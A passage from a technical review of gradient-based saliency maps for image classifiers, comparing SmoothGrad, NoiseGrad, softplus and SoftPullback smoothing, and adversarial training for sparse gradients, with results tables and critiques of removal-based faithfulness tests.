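F-Fidelity was the most reliable of the three. For SmoothGrad-Squared, deleting a random part of the top pixels without fine-tuning also gave −1.00 on both datasets, so the random deletion may matter more than the fine-tuning. When the tests deleted the lowest-ranked pixels first, they all gave the correct order.

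The Grad-CAM results count against ROAR, which ranked the noisiest maps on CIFAR-100 as the best. They also complicate the idea that ROAR prefers blurry maps, because noise makes a map less blurry, and a test that always had this bias would have ranked the noisy maps last. Song and colleagues also had inconclusive results with Grad-CAM, and suggest that its maps are already so coarse that blurring hardly affects them. The bias seems to be strong for pixel-level gradient maps, but it doesn't hold for every kind of map.

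This experiment shows that F-Fidelity can detect noise added to a finished map, but it doesn't compare smoothed maps with unsmoothed ones. Zheng and colleagues also compared Grad-CAM with the raw gradient on 500 ImageNet photographs. Deleting the top-ranked pixels lowered accuracy by an average of 11.2 percentage points with Grad-CAM and 6.7 with the raw gradient. Running the same comparison with SmoothGrad, ranking pixels by magnitude, would answer the question much more directly than the 2019 study did.

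### Sparsity changes the scores too

Vandersmissen and Oramas compared eight methods on a subset of ImageNet and found that different scores favoured different kinds of map. They suspected that sparsity was responsible, by which they mean that most values are close to zero, not exactly zero. To test this, they blurred the SmoothGrad maps and scored them again on a ResNet-50:

| Score | Better if | SmoothGrad | SmoothGrad, blurred |
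|---|---|---|---|
| Insertion | higher | 0.387 | 0.565 |
| Deletion | lower | 0.101 | 0.109 |
| ROAD | lower | 0.447 | 0.185 |
| Average drop | lower | 97.0% | 49.1% |

Insertion starts from a blank image and adds pixels, top-ranked first. Deletion starts from the full image and removes them in the same order. Each score is the network's average output for the class along the way. Blurring moved SmoothGrad from last to third among the eight methods on ROAD, but made its deletion score slightly worse. Whether blurring appears to help therefore depends on which score is reported.

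The reason is clearest for average drop, which multiplies the image by the map, scaled to between 0 and 1, and measures how much the output falls. If most of the map is close to zero, the product is a nearly black image that the network fails to recognise, even if the few bright pixels are the ones it relies on.

Part of the large improvement on ROAD may also come from undoing the damage done by discarding negative values. Vandersmissen and Oramas set these values to zero before scoring, so a pixel with a strongly negative gradient ranks at the bottom. If they blurred the maps after this step, such a pixel would regain some rank from its positive neighbours.

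According to *Rethinking Saliency Maps* (Elisha, Cohen and colleagues, 2026), one existing score for explanations of why a network chose one class over another can behave erratically on dense maps, because it uses a threshold that assumes the map has many zeros.

Maps with many exact zeros are best compared at removal levels below their share of non-zero pixels, since they don't rank the rest.

### Randomising the network

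In 2018, Adebayo and colleagues proposed a check that deletes no pixels. As Srinivas and Fleuret describe it, replacing the network's learned parameters with random ones should change the map, and so should training the network on data with random labels. A map that stays the same in these cases can't depend on what the network has learned.

Srinivas and Fleuret point out that gradient maps fail a strict version of this check. The last layer of a network usually adds a constant, or bias, to each class score, and randomising this bias changes the score but not the gradient. SmoothGrad and MoreauGrad fail too, because adding a constant to the score changes neither the average gradient used by SmoothGrad nor the proximal point used by MoreauGrad. This seems a minor failing for a map of pixels, because the bias is the same for every image.

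A more important limitation is that a poor map can pass the check. For example, shuffling the raw gradient's pixels in a fixed way produces a map that highlights the wrong places but still passes, because it changes whenever the gradient does. The check can therefore rule out a method, but it can't rank the methods that pass.

Failing the randomisation test can also be misleading. If the map is multiplied by the image, the maps of an MNIST digit show its outline both before and after randomisation, even if the gradients have nothing in common. Smoothing might have a similar effect, since Bansal and colleagues found that it can make the maps of two different networks more alike. A fair check of SmoothGrad would therefore leave out the multiplication and compare how far randomisation reduces similarity for SmoothGrad and for the raw gradient.

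### MoreauGrad

Zhang and Farnia report no removal test in the main text of the MoreauGrad paper. Gong and colleagues included Sparse MoreauGrad in their step-by-step deletion test, but its maps can run out of non-zero pixels, so the result isn't good evidence about the pixels it does select.

Group-Sparse MoreauGrad would probably do well in ROAR, but for a questionable reason, since its top-ranked pixels come in connected blocks, much like the random rectangles. To separate the effect of the blocks' location from that of their shape, a tester could also delete the same number of equally sized blocks at random locations and measure how much more accuracy falls when the map's blocks are deleted.

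## Can the model be smoothed instead of the map?

SmoothGrad already smooths the model in one sense, because its map is the raw gradient of the blurred score, and *Smoothed Geometry for Robust Attribution* (2020) treats that blurred score as a different model. One can also smooth a network by adding noise to its weights, softening its activation functions, or training it to have a clean raw gradient.

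Adding noise to the weights or softening the activation functions produces a map of a modified network rather than the one in use. Mehrpanah, Gamba and colleagues (2025) call the resulting distortion an "explanation gap" in *On the Complexity-Faithfulness Trade-off of Gradient-Based Explanations*. Retraining avoids this gap because the map is the raw gradient of the network in use, but the retrained network differs from the original.

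### Noise in the weights

Bykov, Hedström and colleagues (2022) proposed NoiseGrad, which perturbs the network instead of the image. It multiplies each weight by a separate random number, drawn from a Gaussian with mean 1, and computes the perturbed network's gradient map. It repeats this for many perturbed networks and averages the maps. The result is the raw gradient of the networks' average score. FusionGrad adds noise to both the image and the weights.

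The user sets the noise level by its effect on accuracy. Bykov and colleagues recommend noise that lowers the network's advantage over guessing by about 5%. With ten classes and an original accuracy of 90%, accuracy should fall to 86%. For FusionGrad, they halve both noise levels and use ten noisy images and ten noisy networks, which takes 100 gradients if every image goes through every network.

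In the three-pixel example, if NoiseGrad multiplies the two weights inside the ReLU by noise with a standard deviation of 0.2, the unit's input varies about as much as it does under SmoothGrad with σ = 0.1. If the threshold and the average of the other weights stay the same, the NoiseGrad map is about (3, 4.1, 2.2), compared with (3, 3.9, 2.0) for SmoothGrad. The methods differ more when a pixel's value is 0, because noise in its weights doesn't change the first layer's output, while SmoothGrad adds as much noise to that pixel as to any other.

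Bykov and colleagues developed NoiseGrad from a hypothesis about why SmoothGrad works. Noise at 10–20% of the pixel range lowers accuracy considerably, so many noisy copies must cross the boundary between classes. The researchers suggest that SmoothGrad gets its signal near this boundary, where the network's output is steepest. This is plausible for softmax probabilities, which change fastest when two classes are about equally likely, but there is no particular reason to expect a class score taken before the softmax to be steepest there.

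The experiments used a small ResNet and 256 images of MNIST digits pasted onto random CIFAR photographs. Localisation measures how many of the highest-ranked pixels lie on the digit. Faithfulness is the correlation between the total map value of a group of pixels and the change in the network's output from replacing those pixels. Sensitivity is the largest relative change in the map under small changes to the image.

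| Map | Localisation (higher is better) | Faithfulness (higher is better) | Sensitivity (lower is better) | Sparseness (higher is sparser) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw gradient | 0.732 | 0.341 | 0.076 | 0.627 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.826 | 0.347 | 0.059 | 0.531 |
| NoiseGrad | 0.835 | 0.364 | 0.022 | 0.579 |
| FusionGrad | 0.844 | 0.370 | 0.015 | 0.572 |

The clearest gain over SmoothGrad is in sensitivity, while the gains in faithfulness and localisation are small. In a separate localisation test, NoiseGrad beat SmoothGrad on all six networks, but by only 0.001 to 0.022. Localisation tests also assume that the network ignores the background, which Kim and colleagues' experiment with random patches gives reason to doubt.

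NoiseGrad takes more computation than SmoothGrad for the same number of copies, because it draws a random number for every weight instead of every pixel value. A ResNet-50 has about 25 million weights, while a 224 by 224 colour image has about 150,000 values. Each copy also has different weights, so the copies are harder to process together.

### Softer activation functions

Dombrowski, Alber and colleagues (2019), in *Explanations can be manipulated and geometry is to blame*, smooth the network by replacing each ReLU with a softplus:

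softplus(z) = log(1 + e^(βz))/β

The slope of this function rises gradually from 0 to 1 around z = 0, and the rise is more gradual when β is smaller. With a large β, the function is almost a ReLU. The map is the raw gradient of the altered network, so it takes one forward and one backward pass. Dombrowski and colleagues consider 10 to 50 of each typical for SmoothGrad.

For a network with a single ReLU, they proved that softplus gives the same map as SmoothGrad with infinitely many copies, if the noise follows a logistic distribution instead of a Gaussian, which has a similar shape. The noise this requires in the ReLU's input has a standard deviation of about 1.8/β. In the three-pixel example, SmoothGrad with σ = 0.1 gives that input a standard deviation of about 0.14, which corresponds to β ≈ 13. The softplus map is then (3, 3.9, 2.0), the same as SmoothGrad's to one decimal place.

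Dombrowski and colleagues say that the proof doesn't extend to deep networks, where they report only that the two maps look similar. One reason it doesn't extend is that a single β corresponds to different amounts of pixel noise for units with different weights. Another is that softplus changes the values each layer passes on. At an input of 0, a ReLU outputs 0 but a softplus with β = 0.8 outputs 0.87. These differences can build up over layers and change the scores, or even the predicted class.

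Their main concern was manipulation. They altered an image by gradient descent so that its map approached a chosen target while the network's output stayed nearly constant. For instance, they gave a picture of a dog the map of a cat. They tried this on VGG16 with 100 images for each of six explanation methods. The resulting maps closely resembled their targets, and the predicted class never changed.

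On a manipulated image, lowering β or increasing SmoothGrad's noise recovered something close to the original map. When the attacker targeted the smoothed maps directly, the two kinds were about equally robust, and both were much more robust than unsmoothed maps. This agrees with the theory. Dombrowski and colleagues proved that, for softplus networks, the upper bound on how fast a map scaled to length 1 can change along a surface of constant score is proportional to β. This resembles SmoothGrad's bound of L/σ, since β plays the role of 1/σ.

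These tests show that softplus gives similar protection with less computation, but they don't show that its maps are equally faithful. Dombrowski and colleagues also noticed that gradient maps at small β come to resemble those of Guided Backprop and layer-wise relevance propagation. That is slightly worrying, given findings that Guided Backprop partly reconstructs the image.

### Softening only the backward pass

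Softening only the backward pass leaves the scores unchanged, because the forward pass still uses the original network. Satkiewicz, Corizzo and Pietroń (2025) do this in *Pulling Back the Curtain on Deep Networks* with a method called SoftPullback. In an ordinary backward pass, a ReLU multiplies the signal by 1 if its input z was positive and by 0 otherwise. SoftPullback multiplies it by Φ(z/τ) instead, where τ sets the amount of softening. A max-pooling unit normally sends the whole signal back to its largest input, but SoftPullback divides the signal among the inputs, with larger shares for larger values.

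The multiplier Φ(z/τ) is the share of noisy copies in which the ReLU would be on if the noise in its input had a standard deviation of τ. SoftPullback is therefore identical to SmoothGrad for a single layer of ReLUs if each unit's τ equals σ times the length of its weight vector.

With more layers, SoftPullback treats the noise in different units as independent, though it isn't. For example, if one ReLU feeds directly into another, the second changes nothing, so SmoothGrad still gives a slope of 0.5 at x = 0. SoftPullback multiplies two gates of 0.5 and gives 0.25. In general, its map for a deep network isn't the gradient of any function, so it doesn't give the sensitivity of the original score, or exactly that of a smoothed one.

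The practical results are still good. Satkiewicz and colleagues compared the methods on 1,000 ImageNet photographs and used a separate set of image mosaics to test localisation. PVT in the table is a transformer.

| Network | Map | Infidelity (lower is better) | Localisation (higher is better) | Faithfulness correlation (higher is better) | Sensitivity (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
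| ResNet-50 | SmoothGrad | 66.9 | 0.640 | 0.331 | 0.639 |
| ResNet-50 | FusionGrad | 58.5 | 0.634 | 0.344 | 0.855 |
| ResNet-50 | SoftPullback | 6.0 | 0.746 | 0.389 | 0.119 |
| VGG11 | SmoothGrad | 52.0 | 0.562 | 0.513 | 0.781 |
| VGG11 | FusionGrad | 38.7 | 0.561 | 0.506 | 0.955 |
| VGG11 | SoftPullback | 16.3 | 0.614 | 0.606 | 0.212 |
| PVT | SmoothGrad | 8.8 | 0.594 | 0.096 | 0.569 |
| PVT | FusionGrad | 6.7 | 0.606 | 0.101 | 0.979 |
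| PVT | SoftPullback | 6.3 | 0.617 | 0.119 | 1.066 |

SoftPullback was also much faster. For ten images on ResNet-50, it took 0.10 seconds, compared with 2.6 for SmoothGrad and 5.7 for FusionGrad.

SoftPullback's advantage is clear on the two convolutional networks but mixed on PVT, where it was the most sensitive of the three methods. Another faithfulness measure correlates a pixel group's map values with how much the score varies when the test perturbs that group. SmoothGrad did better on this measure on both VGG11 (0.385 against 0.375) and PVT (0.280 against 0.164).

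The huge drop in infidelity on ResNet-50 probably exaggerates the improvement. The test rescales each map to best fit the score changes, so no map should do worse than a blank one. The raw gradient's infidelity was 83.3, so a blank map's must be at least that high, and SoftPullback would account for at least 93% of the squared score changes. Yet its faithfulness correlation is only 0.389. The two tests alter the image differently, but part of the discrepancy may arise because predicting the average fall in score lowers a map's infidelity without raising its correlation, which depends only on how well the map predicts which changes cause the larger falls.

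The amount of softening also matters. Lowering τ for the ReLUs from 0.6 to 0.3 raised SoftPullback's infidelity on ResNet-50 from 6.0 to 25.5, so users have to choose τ as carefully as σ.

These experiments also cast doubt on the benefit of noisy weights. On all three networks, FusionGrad had lower infidelity than SmoothGrad but higher sensitivity, whereas Bykov and colleagues had found its sensitivity to be far lower. The experiments did not include NoiseGrad on its own.

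One of the controls resembles MoreauGrad in using a displacement of the image as its map. It takes five steps of fixed length along the raw gradient to raise the class score, and the map is the total displacement. MoreauGrad instead lowers the score and penalises distance. The control's infidelity on the three networks (29.5, 18.5 and 4.5) was between about a third and a half of SmoothGrad's, but its sensitivity was much higher. This suggests that displacement maps can predict larger changes fairly well, though it is only indirect evidence about MoreauGrad.

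### Training for a sparse gradient

Smilkov and colleagues found that training with noise produces cleaner maps. Gong and colleagues later chose the training method to suit the kind of map they wanted. They argue that making a finished map sparse discards information about the network. In one of their examples, doing so cut a deletion-based fidelity score by more than 82%. If the network's raw gradient is already sparse, the map doesn't need altering.

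Their method relies on a link between adversarial training and the size of the gradient. Suppose an attacker may change each pixel by at most ε and wants to raise the training loss as much as possible. For small changes, the loss rises by approximately the sum of δᵢgᵢ, where δᵢ is the change to pixel i and gᵢ is the gradient of the loss. The best attack brightens every pixel with a positive gradient by ε and darkens every pixel with a negative one by ε. The loss then rises by

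ε · Σᵢ |gᵢ|

For example, if the gradient is (3, −2, 0.1) and ε = 0.01, the attack is (0.01, −0.01, 0.01) and the loss rises by 0.051. A network that learns to withstand such attacks therefore learns to keep the sum of the gradient's absolute values small. Sparse MoreauGrad puts the same kind of penalty on the displacement of the pixels, and it favours a few large values over many small ones.

Other restrictions on the attacker lead to other penalties. If an attack δ costs the attacker h(δ), the corresponding penalty on the gradient is the Fenchel conjugate of h:

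h*(g) = max over δ of [ Σᵢ δᵢgᵢ − h(δ) ]

Gong and colleagues start from the penalty they want and work out the attack that produces it:

| Restriction on the attack | Penalty on the gradient | Intended effect on the map |
|---|---|---|
| Each pixel changes by at most ε | ε times the sum of absolute values | Few important pixels |
| The change to each block of pixels has length at most ε | ε times the sum of the blocks' lengths | Few important blocks |
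| Each pixel changes freely up to ε₁, then at a cost of (\|δᵢ\| − ε₁)²/(4ε₂) | ε₁ times the sum of absolute values plus ε₂ times the sum of squares (the "elastic net") | Few important pixels, with a more stable choice of pixels |

The penalty applies to the gradient of the loss, while the map shows the gradient of the class probability. When the network gives the correct class a probability near 1, as it often does on its training images, the two gradients differ only in sign.

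The link is exact only for tiny attacks. Changing every value of a 224 by 224 colour image by 0.01 moves the image by a distance of 3.9, over which a network's gradient may change a lot. The paper also found that adding the penalty directly to the loss in ordinary training failed to produce structured maps, which suggests that the penalty isn't the whole explanation. Gong and colleagues attribute the failure to difficult optimisation, but adversarial training may also do something that the approximation leaves out.

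The classifiers were EfficientNets trained on ImageNette. In the table, the Gini index measures how strongly a few pixels dominate the map, and a high value doesn't require exact zeros. DiffROAR compares how useful images remain for training after removing either the top-ranked or the bottom-ranked pixels. A higher value means the map better separates useful pixels from useless ones.

| Training | Gini index | DiffROAR | Accuracy |
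|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 46.53% | 1.81% | 89.04% |
| Absolute values, ε = 0.01 | 56.73% | 2.95% | 90.46% |
| Absolute values, ε = 0.05 | 62.04% | 2.12% | 84.13% |
| Absolute values, ε = 0.10 | 65.53% | 1.97% | 78.85% |
| Blocks, ε = 0.10 | 50.07% | 2.57% | 86.83% |
| Elastic net, ε₁ = 0.01, ε₂ = 0.05 | 57.35% | 3.24% | 87.67% |

The mildest training made the map sparser without reducing accuracy. Stronger training made it sparser still, but lowered accuracy by up to ten percentage points, and the DiffROAR score fell almost to its starting value. So the sparsest maps were not the best at identifying useful pixels. Even the best DiffROAR score was low in absolute terms.

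In both the retraining and attack tests by Gong and colleagues, adversarial training stabilised the maps more than applying SmoothGrad or MoreauGrad to an ordinary network did. Adversarial training needs at least one extra gradient per update to construct the attack, but once the network is trained, each map takes a single backward pass.

### Smoothing inside the network

In *Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps*, Bhusal, Alam and Rastogi (2026) combine adversarial training with smoothing inside the network. After the first block of layers, they blur each feature map with a small Gaussian filter, mix the blurred maps using learned weights, and add the result to the original feature maps. The blur stays in the network after training. It acts on neighbouring positions within one image, whereas SmoothGrad averages over many noisy copies of the image.

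The experiments used Fashion-MNIST (small pictures of clothes), CIFAR-10 and ImageNette. Relative output stability divides the relative change in the map by the change in the network's scores and takes the worst case among nearby images with the same predicted class. The results below are for the raw gradient.

| Data | Measure | Ordinary training | Adversarial training | Adversarial training with blur |
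|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fashion-MNIST | Accuracy | 89.9% | 79.9% | 80.3% |
| Fashion-MNIST | Gini index (higher is sparser) | 0.54 | 0.74 | 0.73 |
| Fashion-MNIST | Relative output stability (lower is better) | 11.03 | 13.12 | 11.77 |
| CIFAR-10 | Accuracy | 90.9% | 80.5% | 80.8% |
| CIFAR-10 | Gini index | 0.49 | 0.68 | 0.67 |
| CIFAR-10 | Relative output stability | 2.33 | 2.55 | 2.54 |
| ImageNette | Accuracy | 96.3% | 70.8% | 66.6% |
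| ImageNette | Gini index | 0.51 | 0.53 | 0.54 |
| ImageNette | Relative output stability | 2.74 | 2.88 | 2.77 |

Adversarial training made the maps sparser but worsened their relative output stability. The blur restored some of that stability, but never fully to the level of the ordinary network, and on CIFAR-10 it made almost no difference.

The loss of stability may be partly an artefact of the measure. Adversarial training makes a network's scores change less when the image changes. The measure divides by this change in scores, so it can get worse even if the map changes no more than before. When Bhusal and colleagues added random noise to the images and compared the maps directly, adversarial training made the maps more similar, and the blur increased the similarity further. They used structural similarity, which tends to be higher for sparse maps, so some of the gain from adversarial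 training may come from sparsity alone. This hardly applies to the blur, which left sparsity almost unchanged.

They also ran the removal test ROAD. With the blur, the score rose from 0.13 to 0.19 on ImageNette and changed little on the other two datasets. Since blurring a finished map can improve this score without adding information about the network, the rise is weak evidence that the maps are more faithful.

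The accuracy losses are large, especially on ImageNette, where Gong and colleagues obtained a much sparser map with no loss. The two groups used different networks, and Bhusal and colleagues trained against an attack that took 20 steps instead of one but could change each pixel by at most 1/255 instead of 0.01. Their adversarially trained network also classified only 12.2% of attacked ImageNette images correctly, so the training may have worked badly there. They don't report a network that combines ordinary training with the blur, which would show whether the blur helps without adversarial training, and they don't compare their maps with SmoothGrad's.

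In a survey, 65 graduate students with computer vision experience rated maps from the three networks from 1 to 5. Their average trust in the classification was 2.02 for the ordinary network, 3.08 after adversarial training, and 3.14 with the blur as well. The ordinary network was the most accurate of the three by about ten percentage points on both datasets in the survey, so a cleaner map can evidently make people trust a less accurate classifier more.

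### Does the new map explain the old network?

One objection to retraining is that it produces a different network. Suppose a hospital's classifier detects pneumonia partly from a faint pattern left by one type of scanner. Adversarial training might remove the network's reliance on that pattern, and the new map would then highlight only the lungs. That map would accurately explain the new network, but not the old network's diagnoses. It could also hide the problem from someone who assumed that both networks worked the same way.

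The reply is that the hospital can deploy the new network. The map then explains the network that makes the decisions, and the raw gradient needs no smoothing that might distort it. Gong and colleagues make essentially this point when they note that their method changes how the network is trained and leaves the definition of the map unchanged.

The reply holds if the hospital replaces the network and accepts any loss of accuracy. It doesn't help an investigator who wants to know why the old network misdiagnosed a patient last year, or an outside auditor who can't retrain the network. A clean raw gradient also doesn't guarantee good predictions about larger changes to the image, such as hiding part of a lung, so the hospital still has to measure the new map's infidelity.
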